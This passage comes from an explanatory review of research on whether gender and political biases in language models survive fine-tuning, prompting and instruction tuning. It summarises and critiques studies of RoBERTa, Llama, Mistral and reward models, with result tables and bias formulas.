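The researchers compared the unadapted models with four kinds of fine-tuning on a set of tweet summaries. *Standard fine-tuning* updates every parameter. *Adapter tuning* adds small new layers and trains only those, *prefix-tuning* trains only a set of vectors placed before the input, and the fourth method updates only the model's last layer. Averaging the results over the nine models gives these left shares:

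| Method | Tweets 25% left | Tweets 50% left | Tweets 75% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 51% | 55% | 72% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 64% | 71% | 80% |
| Adapter tuning | 53% | 63% | 74% |
| Prefix-tuning | 63% | 68% | 75% |
| Last layer only | 60% | 64% | 77% |

After standard fine-tuning, summaries of tweets that were three-quarters right-leaning were mostly left-leaning. Adapters added the least bias on average and barely lowered BART's summary quality, but the smallest T5 was more biased with adapters than with standard fine-tuning. Training fewer parameters also lost most of its advantage when the researchers fine-tuned on tweets about a single topic, either COVID-19 or elections.

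Huang and colleagues interpret these results as adaptation amplifying a bias that the models already had. The study varies the adaptation but not the pretraining, so it can't establish this. The extra bias may instead come from the example summaries used for fine-tuning, if those lean left. The classifier may also be mislabelling summaries. It was 92% accurate on tweets, but the researchers don't report its accuracy on generated summaries. With prefix-tuning, the largest T5's summaries were about 99% left whether the tweets were 25%, 50% or 75% left. A summariser whose slant doesn't change with its input is probably broken, and the classifier may be labelling its generic sentences as left-leaning.

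### Evidence from newer models

A limited search found no study that repeated the partisan pretraining on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work uses *personas*, which are prompts that tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person.

Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025), in *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, gave a model based on Llama 3.1 8B 60 personas from the four corners of the political compass and had it detect hate in memes. They measured agreement between personas with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly. Personas from the same corner agreed at an average of 0.863, and personas from different corners at 0.851. Explicitly describing the personas as left or right made a somewhat larger difference on a second dataset of tweets with images, where agreement was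 about 0.85 within each side and 0.81 between them.

Debevc and colleagues tested political personas on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. In hate speech detection, the persona mattered less than the model's size or the group the post targeted. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that personas barely changed overall accuracy but produced consistent ideological differences in moderation decisions, which is closer to the RoBERTa results.

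None of these studies replaces the missing experiment. A persona doesn't change the model's parameters, and a model can adopt a conservative voice while still judging hate speech by the concept it learned in training. Partisan pretraining could change that concept, so the small effects of personas don't rule out a larger effect of partisan text on current models.

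## Does gender bias survive fine-tuning for a specific task?

In a direct test of the bias transfer hypothesis on an older masked language model, making the pretrained model less biased barely reduced bias in the classifier built on it. The fine-tuning data alone could produce most of the gender gap. But in a second task, a bias from pretraining persisted even after every comment about the affected groups was removed from the fine-tuning data. In other experiments, some kinds of early mitigation did carry over to the classifier, and the usual bias scores for pretrained models predicted classifier behavior poorly.

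### The two tasks

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks. In the first, the model reads an online biography and predicts the person's occupation. The dataset contains over 400,000 biographies from Common Crawl, covering 28 occupations. It doesn't record how people describe their own gender, so the researchers grouped the biographies by pronoun. They used a version of the dataset with the pronouns deleted, so the classifier could pick up gender only from other words, such as "mother".

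The extrinsic measure is the ratio from the earlier surgeon example, the true positive rate for women divided by the rate for men. For an occupation *y* and a pronoun *g*,

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{y,g} = P(\text{prediction} = y \mid \text{occupation} = y,\ \text{pronoun} = g), \qquad \text{ratio}_y = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{y,\text{she}}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{y,\text{he}}}$$

The intrinsic measure uses sentences such as "She is a surgeon" and "He applied for the position of surgeon":

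$$\text{intrinsic bias}_y = \ln\frac{p_{y,\text{she}}}{\pi_{y,\text{she}}} - \ln\frac{p_{y,\text{he}}}{\pi_{y,\text{he}}}$$

*p* is the model's probability for the sentence with the occupation visible, and π is the probability with the occupation hidden. Suppose the model gives "she" a probability of 0.2 and "he" 0.8 for a surgeon, but 0.4 and 0.6 when the occupation is hidden. The score is ln(0.5) − ln(1.33), or about −0.98, and a negative score indicates a male association.

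Dividing by π removes any general preference for "he", so a model that prefers "he" equally for every job would score zero. *Stereotype and Skew* (de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues, 2021) calls this general preference *skew* and uses *stereotype* only for differences between jobs. It reports that a similar correction removed skew from a model's predictions but made the stereotypes worse.

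The second task is to detect toxic comments among just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human annotators had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The researchers looked at 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim". Their extrinsic measure uses the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flags as toxic:

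$$\text{ratio}_i = \frac{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{not toxic, mentions term } i)}{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{not toxic})}$$

If a classifier flagged 5% of all harmless comments but 30% of the harmless ones that mention "gay", the ratio for "gay" would be 6. (The paper's formula has its labels reversed, but the text describes this ratio.) For the intrinsic measure, the pretrained model completed sentences such as "My gay friend is ___", and a second model scored how negative the 20 most likely words were.

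### Changing the pretrained model

The researchers altered RoBERTa in several ways before fine-tuning it. They replaced all its parameters with random ones, which amounts to skipping pretraining. They added random noise to its *embeddings*, the lists of numbers with which the model represents each token at its input. For the biographies, they also applied SentDebias, a method that finds the directions in which male and female words differ and subtracts them from each embedding *h*:

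$$\hat{h} = h - \gamma\sum_{j}\langle h, v_j\rangle v_j$$

The vectors *v* are the gender directions. The standard strength, γ = 1, removes the embedding's entire component in those directions. At γ = 50, the strongest setting, the gender component becomes 49 times as large and points the opposite way.

The table shows the correlation between the original biases and those after each change, across occupations or identity terms. A value near 1 means that the same occupations or terms had the largest biases before and after the change.

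| Change before fine-tuning | Biographies, intrinsic | Biographies, extrinsic | Comments, intrinsic | Comments, extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |

The first row is the most surprising. A model with random parameters doesn't associate surgeons or nurses with either gender, yet after fine-tuning it made nearly the same pattern of mistakes on women's biographies as the pretrained model. It was also fairly accurate, at 80.4% against the pretrained model's 86.3%. SentDebias reduced the intrinsic bias, but the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

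A correlation measures whether the pattern of gaps stayed the same, not whether the gaps shrank, so it would still be 1 if every gap had halved on a logarithmic scale. The paper's charts show that the gaps in the biographies task also stayed about the same size. In the comments task, noise or a lack of pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", didn't shrink and sometimes grew.

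The first row shows that the biographies can create the bias without pretraining. Pretraining could still contribute to the bias in a pretrained model, because two sources can each be enough to produce the same bias.

SentDebias may also have failed because it works by subtracting a gender direction, which would leave open whether removing a pretrained bias helps. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) deliberately avoided such methods in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, because they expected them to improve a bias score without changing how a program behaves. Earlier research had found that each word keeps the same close neighbours after the subtraction, so "nurse" could still sit among other stereotypically female jobs.

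### How much the fine-tuning data explain

In the unmodified model, intrinsic and extrinsic bias were correlated, at 0.43 for the biographies and 0.59 for the comments. This looks like transfer, but the same stereotypes may simply occur in both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data. To check, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

$$\ln(\text{ratio}_y) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{intrinsic bias}_y + \beta_2 \times \text{share of "she"}_y$$

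where the last term is the share of an occupation's biographies that use "she". Across all the pretrained versions, β₂ was 0.633. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of "she" therefore went with a rise of 6.5% in the ratio of true positive rates, for example from 0.80 to 0.85. The intrinsic score had a tiny effect in the wrong direction. Reducing it by 0.3, about as much as debiasing did for nurses, went with a change of only 0.5%.

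The result was different for the comments, where the main predictor from the fine-tuning data was the share of a term's appearances that were in toxic comments. A ten-point rise in that share went with a 6.3% rise in the false positive rate, while a one-standard-deviation rise in the pretrained model's negative sentiment went with a 3.7% rise. The paper emphasises that the first effect is larger. But in the unmodified model, the coefficient for sentiment was 0.57 before the researchers controlled for the toxic share and 0.59 afterwards. It should have fallen if shared stereotypes in the fine-tuning data explained the link with pretraining.

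The regression also predicts that if 15% of surgeons' biographies used "she", raising that share to 50% would lift the ratio from 0.77 to about 0.96 and remove most of the gap. The researchers tried balancing the data by discarding biographies with the more common pronoun in each occupation, but the gaps hardly moved. The pattern of bias after balancing had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. The 6.5% figure therefore describes the data and does not estimate the effect of adding women's biographies.

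Once every occupation is half women, gender alone no longer helps the classifier guess the job. Balancing may still have failed because female and male surgeons, for example, write about different things, or because the pretrained model brings associations of its own. Training a model from scratch on the balanced data would help to separate these explanations, but the paper includes no such test.

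Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found some support for the first explanation. They repeated much of the experiment with BERT, and balancing failed again. They then deleted from the biographies the 75 words whose representations in BERT were closest to those of "he" or "she". The gap shrank in every occupation for the pretrained model, although they show this only in charts. When they also skipped pretraining, the gap almost disappeared. The remaining clues to gender in the text had therefore caused part of the bias, and changing the number of women had not removed them.

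Adding gender-swapped copies avoids the problem differently, because each sentence then appears with both genders and the same wording otherwise. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict pronouns, once on ordinary text and once on text with swapped copies. The second version had less skew and less stereotype. This agrees with the earlier result that adding swapped copies to the task data reduced bias in coreference programs. However, BERT's training task here was almost the same as the test, so success was more likely than it would be for a biography classifier.

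### Removing the identity terms

In the comments task, Steed and colleagues also removed fine-tuning comments that mention identity terms, both with and without pretraining. The table gives the correlation between the resulting biases and those of the ordinary model.

| | All comments kept | Comments with identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the ordinary model) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

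The pretrained classifier kept almost the same pattern of bias even when its fine-tuning data no longer mentioned these groups. It labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Without pretraining, the classifier learned much of the pattern from the fine-tuning comments, even when they mentioned a term only a few times. The original pattern disappeared only when the researchers removed both the pretraining and the mentions of these groups.

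The likely mechanism is that pretraining led the model to associate "gay" with insults, because people often use the word as an insult on the web. Fine-tuning then trained the classifier to label insults as toxic, and it began to treat "gay" as toxic too. A model that has never seen the word has no such association. This also explains why deleting mentions of the word is a poor remedy for a pretrained model, since it removes the harmless comments from which the classifier could have learned to treat the word differently.

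This finding qualifies the paper's main claim that fine-tuning data matter most. Those data do explain more of the differences between groups, but a developer who cleaned only them would still have had a classifier that penalised harmless comments by gay people. The model that skipped pretraining didn't have this bias, but it wasn't a practical alternative. Even when trained on all the comments, it was only 67.4% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained model.

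### Mitigation that carried over

A bias correction made early in training can survive later fine-tuning. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while reducing its bias. They then discarded the final layer, which produces the labels, and fine-tuned the rest on a second dataset with no further correction.

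For hate speech, the intermediate training penalised the model whenever removing a group term such as "Muslim" changed its prediction. For gender, a second network predicted the gender of the person in the text from the model's internal representation, and the model was trained to make those predictions fail. The table shows one transfer of each kind. False alarms are the percentage of harmless *New York Times* sentences mentioning a group that were labelled hateful by the model. The gender gap is the difference in score between the two kinds of WinoBias sentence.

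| Training | False alarms, hate speech | Gender gap, WinoBias |
|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only | 26.9% | 8.0 |
| Another dataset first, no bias correction | 23.0% | 10.5 |
| Another dataset first, with bias correction | 18.8% | 9.3 |
| Bias correction on the final dataset itself | 16.3% | not reported |

The hate speech correction survived a full round of ordinary fine-tuning, although correcting the bias in the final task worked better. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points for the models trained on the final dataset alone.

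For gender, the result was weak. The intermediate dataset was the collection of biographies, and the final task was coreference. Training on the biographies first widened the gender gap, and the correction removed only about half of the increase, so a model not trained on the biographies was still the least biased of the three. Jin and colleagues also tried to correct three kinds of bias in a single model. One version had a gender gap of only 4.9, but that figure comes from the one run out of six that produced a usable coreference model.

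The successful transfers occurred partly because fine-tuning makes the largest changes where they would reduce the new loss fastest. After the correction, the model gave group terms little weight. Small changes to its parameters barely altered that weight, so they could do little to reduce the new loss by restoring it. SentDebias edits the embeddings without teaching the rest of the model to do a task fairly, so it offers no such protection. This may be why the two studies reached different conclusions about early mitigation. But Jin and colleagues changed the model through fine-tuning, so their success doesn't show that less biased pretraining text would have the same effect.

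Freezing the corrected parameters was less reliable. It reduced false alarms in one hate speech transfer from 24.7% to 15.6%, but raised them from 18.8% to 35.4% in the reverse direction. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model is less able to learn the new task and relies on simple clues, such as whether a group term appears.

Bias can also survive when the adapted model writes text. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) studied associations between names and nationalities in summarisation in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* For example, a summariser might add that a person with a Korean-sounding name is South Korean when the article never mentions a nationality. Changing the adaptation method and the fine-tuning data could make these additions less frequent, but Ladhak and colleagues found that the types of bias stayed the same. Unlike an occupation classifier,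 which can only choose among 28 labels, a summariser can add details from what it learned in pretraining. Because the study concerns nationality, it is better evidence for bias transfer in general than for the transfer of gender bias.

### Do the two kinds of measure agree?

Any comparison of bias in a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version depends on how bias is measured. If an intrinsic score doesn't capture the association that matters for the task, a researcher could conclude that bias didn't transfer when it did.

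Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this on word vectors, which stay the same whatever the context. Their intrinsic measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for example, whether male words lie closer to career words and female words closer to family words. For a word *w* and two lists *A* and *B*, it starts from

$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

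where the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. The test then compares these values for male and female words. The researchers made the vectors more and less biased, built hundreds of coreference and hate speech programs on them, and looked for a correlation between the WEAT score and the programs' bias.

There was no reliable relationship between gender bias in word vectors and gender bias in the programs that used them. The clearest positive relationship was in English coreference, and only with one of the two methods for making vectors. The choice of method could even reverse the programs' bias. On the same English tweets, programs using vectors from one method were 10 points more precise on hate speech against men than against women, while programs using vectors from the other were 4 points less precise.

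Part of the disagreement came from mismatched word lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the extrinsic tests. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. An intrinsic score can thus predict a task's bias if it covers the same words and the task depends on the same association. Coreference tests directly measure whether a model links "the nurse" to "she", while hate speech detection also depends on many other associations.

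Newer models gave similarly inconsistent results. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared up to 19 models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For gender, the correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic measures ranged from −0.32 to 0.54. One correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.91 when the researchers replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in the intrinsic test with non-toxic and toxic ones, to match a test of toxic output. The same change had little effect on the two tests of toxicity classifiers, where the correlations remained low, at 0.04 and 0.17.

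Extrinsic measures have problems too, since changing a decoding setting could change the same model's bias score. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1 on five prompts, the share of its sentences that a classifier labeled negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) found that intrinsic measures of bias often disagree. Supposedly neutral templates such as "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" ranked the same sets of professions differently. The researchers also fine-tuned five models on the biographies dataset. Some intrinsic scores correlated strongly with the resulting gender gap, but CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. With only five models, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so this comparison can't reliably rank the measures.

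*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with several extrinsic ones when earlier researchers computed both kinds on the same dataset. When the new study computed the intrinsic measure on WinoBias instead, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in extrinsic bias. The original correlation may have reflected the shared dataset more than any general property of the models.

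Because of this problem, Steed and colleagues chose intrinsic measures known to follow real occupation statistics. They repeated the comments analysis with a second intrinsic measure and got similar results. Their strongest evidence doesn't depend on these scores, because it comes from changing the training itself, by skipping pretraining or removing comments.

### Older classifiers and current models

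Most of these results come from masked models with 110 to 125 million parameters or from older word vectors. The conclusion that fine-tuning data matter more than pretraining applies to a model with all its parameters fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies. Someone who adapts a current causal model by prompting may supply only a few examples or none, so there is no large dataset to overwrite the associations it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning only a small part of the model may also leave more of these associations in place.

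The claim that early mitigation is mostly futile is even narrower, because it rests on tests of SentDebias and random noise in one model, on two English classification tasks. Steed and colleagues never changed the pretraining text, whereas a developer could filter or balance it. In slides about the same study, they recommend careful data curation at both stages, which is a more moderate position than the paper's title suggests.

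The warning about measurement applies more easily to other models because it doesn't depend on a model's size. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) still cites the mismatch as a reason to treat bias as context-dependent. A developer who wants to know whether a hiring tool overlooks female surgeons has to test the tool on surgeons' applications, whatever score its base model gets on CrowS-Pairs.

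## Do instruction tuning and prompting remove the bias?

Instruction tuning and prompting usually don't remove gender stereotypes about jobs. In tests on causal models, prompting often weakened these stereotypes, but the models kept associating the same jobs with the same gender. Political answers are easier to change. Some tuned models moved towards liberal opinions, and researchers have pushed models to the left or right with fewer than 3,000 examples.

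### The same jobs before and after prompting

Sivakumar and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of four causal models on the WinoBias sentences. Unlike many earlier studies, this one used the same measure before and after adaptation. First the model continued a text about the sentence, with no task instructions, and the researchers checked which job it matched to the pronoun. Then they gave it a multiple-choice question about the pronoun, with the two jobs and "Unknown" as the options. The bias for a job *y* is

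$$\text{bias}_y = P(\text{model picks } y \mid \text{he}) - P(\text{model picks } y \mid \text{she})$$

and a model's overall bias is the average size of this difference over 40 jobs, ignoring its direction. If a model picked "developer" in 70% of the sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she", its bias for developers would be 40 points.

The table shows the overall bias without a task prompt and with a prompt that includes three worked examples. The correlations compare the biases for individual jobs before and after prompting. They come from an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024).

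| Model | Bias, no task prompt | Bias, prompt with examples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 25.7 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 11.2 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 27.1 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 29.2 | 0.98 |

Prompts without examples also gave correlations of at least 0.94. The bias fell by about half in the larger Llama model but by only 8% in Falcon, so a high correlation doesn't show how much the bias fell.

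Most of the improvement in the smaller Llama model came from sentences where the grammar determines the answer. With a prompt but no examples, its bias on those sentences fell from 27.7 to 7.3 points. On ambiguous sentences, where "Unknown" is the right answer, its bias rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7. The prompt helped the model find answers that were in the text, but it still guessed by stereotype when there were none. The larger Llama model improved much more on ambiguous sentences, where its bias fell from 38.4 to 17.1.

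The correlations are less surprising than they look, because prompting leaves the parameters unchanged and the researchers gave the same model the same sentences in two formats. The 40 jobs also include both stereotypically male and stereotypically female ones, so two sets of scores will correlate strongly even if they agree only on which jobs belong to which group.

Sivakumar and colleagues also studied other attributes, using questions about social groups from the BBQ-lite dataset. The correlations were at least 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.98 for age, 0.79 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. The result for age means little because it comes from only two groups, old and not old, with five runs each. Two tight clusters of points almost always give a correlation near 1 or −1, whatever the model does. The researchers reported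 only the attributes with statistically significant results, so some of the unreported correlations may be weaker.

### Base models and their tuned versions

The four models had already been through instruction tuning before the first measurement, so the comparison above shows only the effect of prompting. For two of them, Sivakumar and colleagues also tested the base model:

| Model and test | Base model's bias | Tuned model's bias |
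|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no task prompt | 40.9 | 34.1 |
| Mistral 7B, prompt with examples | 23.5 | 29.2 |
| Falcon 40B, no task prompt | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Falcon 40B, prompt without examples | 23.8 | 28.2 |
| Falcon 40B, prompt with examples | 26.2 | 27.1 |

Without a task prompt, instruction tuning reduced the bias by 17% in Mistral and 5% in Falcon. The pattern across jobs hardly changed, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. The researchers suggest that examples in the tuning data meant to reduce bias explain the improvement.

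With a task prompt, however, both tuned models were more biased than their base models. This may be partly because the base models were worse at the task. A model that guesses at random picks each job equally often for "he" and "she", so it has no bias by this measure. When given examples, the base version of Mistral got only 74% of the unambiguous sentences right, against 93% for the tuned version. Lower accuracy can't explain the small difference in Falcon's last row, where the base model was more accurate. Since people mostly use tuned models with prompts, the reduction in the first row is a poor guide to the bias they will see.

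Yahia and colleagues looked for the same persistence inside the models. They disrupted a model's internal representation of the group that a sentence mentions, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotyped version of the sentence. They then restored the original activity at one position and layer at a time to see which parts brought the preference back. They also transplanted activity from base models into their tuned versions and vice versa. In three model families, post-training largely preserved which parts of the network contributed to the stereotypes and changed the preferences only slightly.

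### Can a prompt remove the stereotypes?

Simply asking for fairness barely helps. Mackraz and colleagues added a request to promote gender equality to the question for the smaller Llama model, and its bias fell by only 2 points. A request to embrace misogyny raised it by 5. Sivakumar and colleagues tried more elaborate methods on the same model:

| Prompt | Overall bias | Correlation with unprompted bias |
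|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Request to promote gender equality | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Model explains possible stereotypes before answering | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| 100 examples that contradict stereotypes, mostly about the most biased jobs | 15.1 | 0.91 |
| Question with neutral placeholders first, then with the original words | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| Statement that *most* people in each job are of the less expected gender | 9.3 | −0.47 |
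| Statement that *all* people in each job are of the less expected gender | 18.1 | −0.62 |

The placeholder method worked best, but only on this model. In the other three, the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95.

The last two prompts state, for example, that most or all flutists are men and most or all drummers are women. A negative correlation means that the model now tends to favour women for stereotypically male jobs and men for stereotypically female ones. With the "all" prompt, the model got 95% of the sentences that contradict stereotypes right but only 80% of those that match them, so an employer who used it would have replaced one bias with the opposite one. The "all" prompt didn't reverse the pattern in Falcon, where the correlation stayed at 0.87.

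Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to such instructions. Their evidence comes from four models, and the best of them, Llama 3 70B, improved less with placeholders than the smaller Llama 3 model, at least as measured by correlation. All four are old by current standards, so newer models may follow a request for fairness more reliably.

### Which parties' texts a model predicts best

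Lerner and Yvon compared perplexity on political texts before and after instruction tuning. They tested five base models and their tuned versions from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. The texts, in 37 languages, came from party programmes, national parliaments and the European Parliament.

The models generally predicted social democratic texts best, and far-right and nationalist texts worst. In ten languages, the researchers ranked five party families by how well a model predicted their programmes, giving 4 points for first place and 0 for last. Equal treatment would give every family an average of 2. In the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, social democrats averaged 3.3 and nationalists 0.4. After tuning, these averages were 3.1 and 0.6.

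The European Parliament texts allow a closer comparison, because every sentence exists in the same 21 languages. These are the perplexities for Llama 3.1 70B, with the groups ordered roughly from left to right:

| Group in the European Parliament | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| European United Left/Nordic Green Left | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 21.0 | 24.4 |
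| Liberals and Democrats | 20.6 | 23.8 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | 17.9 | 20.5 |
| Members without a group | 21.7 | 25.2 |

Tuning raised the perplexity of every group's texts by about 15% and barely changed how the groups ranked. Across the eight groups, the correlation between base and tuned perplexity was 0.99 for the Llama and Qwen models and 0.97 for Gemma.

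The two largest groups, one on each side of the centre, did best, while the Greens and the liberals did poorly. Europe of Freedom and Democracy, which the researchers place near the right-hand end, did almost as well as the Socialists, so the pattern isn't a simple preference for the left.

Lerner and Yvon conclude that political unfairness comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning hardly affects it. Their perplexity results support the claim about tuning well, but the claim about pretraining is less certain. Some speeches may simply be harder to predict, which would produce a correlation close to 1 between perplexity before and after tuning even if the training text treated every party equally.

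The differences may still have practical effects. Lerner and Yvon compared each group's perplexity in the base models with how well the tuned models translated its speeches. Groups with higher perplexity tended to get worse translations, with rank correlations between −0.43 and −0.88 on one standard quality score. With only eight groups, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and only those for the two Qwen models were. A small party that relies on machine translation could therefore get worse translations, whether because of bias in the training text or the difficulty of its speeches.

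### When later training changes the answers

Perplexity on speeches doesn't show which opinions a model gives when someone asks for them. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, measured this with 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of the US public by the Pew Research Center. They took the probabilities that nine models gave to the possible answers and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with *N* ordered answers, the score is

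$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale by which one set of answers would have to move to match the other. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always picks the next answer, "a fair amount", scores 0.67, and one that always picks "not at all" scores 0. The table gives the average scores for three base models and for tuned models from the same developers.

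| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Liberal lead over conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI davinci, base | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003, tuned | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | +0.038 |
| OpenAI ada, base | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 | −0.012 |
| OpenAI text-ada-001, tuned | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.696 | −0.011 |
| AI21 j1-grande, base | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
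| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta, tuned | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | +0.008 |

All the base models were closest to moderates. OpenAI's largest tuned models were closest to liberals, and also moved towards people with higher incomes and more education. Santurkar and colleagues note that these groups resemble the raters OpenAI had reported hiring, although the raters for these models are unknown. The shift was smaller for AI21's model and absent for OpenAI's smallest one, so feedback from raters doesn't always have this effect.

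The table also shows that text-davinci-003 matched liberals less well than the base model did. It usually gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer, whereas real liberals disagree with one another. For example, it chose the answer approving of Joe Biden over 99% of the time. Tuning moved the model towards the most common liberal answer and away from the range of liberal opinion.

This is some of the best-known evidence that later training creates a political lean, but it compares released products. The companies had published little about how they made these products, so the two in each pair may differ in more than their tuning.

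Tuning can also make a lean less visible. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared base and tuned models on politicians' social media posts. The share of neutral answers rose from 3% to 22% for Gemma 3 12B, from 5% to 16% for Qwen 2.5 14B, and from 0% to 11% for a Llama model. A test that counts only non-neutral answers could measure the same lean as before, even though users would see it less often.

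Deliberately steering a model's politics leaves less doubt about what caused a shift. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B towards the American right with material from Truth Social, and towards the left with posts from political Reddit forums. A larger model filtered the posts, wrote an instruction for each, and generated pairs of opposing answers for preference alignment, 2,800 for the right and 2,300 for the left. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, on a single graphics processor.

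The models moved in the intended direction on both the political compass test and GPT-4's grading of their opinions. Asked about public education, the right-leaning version of Mistral called it a joke, and the left-leaning version called it a fundamental right. Training on raw posts without instructions worked less well. The measurements are rough, since GPT-4 graded answers to only four distinct questions, and the left-leaning Mistral described itself as a libertarian. But the experiment shows that a few thousand well-chosen examples can override much of what a model learned about politics in pretraining.

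Ordinary tuning data contain far weaker signals. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed models' opinions through post-training and found that instruction tuning largely set them. Preference alignment on widely used datasets then changed them very little, but preference data that the researchers built with sharply contrasting values could override them. This fits the success of *PoliTune*, and it means that preference alignment probably won't change a model's politics much unless the developer intends it to.

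### A political lean without political data

Preference alignment often relies on a *reward model*, a model that scores possible answers so that training can favour the better ones. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three publicly available ones, trained on human preferences, all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

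The left-leaning bias in reward models trained on human preferences could have come from the people who supplied the preferences. To avoid that influence, Fulay and colleagues trained their own reward models to tell true statements from false ones, using Pythia base models of three sizes and four datasets of facts. They removed the little political content they found in the datasets. Of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, 11 still favoured the left, and larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strongest on topics such as climate and labour unions. On taxation, both the preference-trained and the fact-trained reward models favoured the right.

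The researchers tested whether superficial wording could explain this lean by training a simple model that uses only three-word sequences. It showed a similar lean on one dataset but not on the other three. The researchers leave the cause open. Pretraining is a plausible cause, since Pythia was trained on The Pile, where left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones. But GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual. Either way, a developer can't assume that non-political preference data will produce a politically neutral reward model.

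Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give stronger evidence that the base model matters. They had ten reward models score every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, then repeated this with 53 variations of the question. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had used the same preference data for a Llama version and a Gemma version, yet the top answer was "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

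The same difference appeared in the original base models. Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. It concerns broad values rather than party politics, but a political lean could pass in a similar way from a base model into the scores that guide its later training.

### Crossing base models with tuning data

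The clearest way to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning is to tune each base model on each instruction dataset. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this to study 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. This gave 12 models, each scored on all 32 biases.

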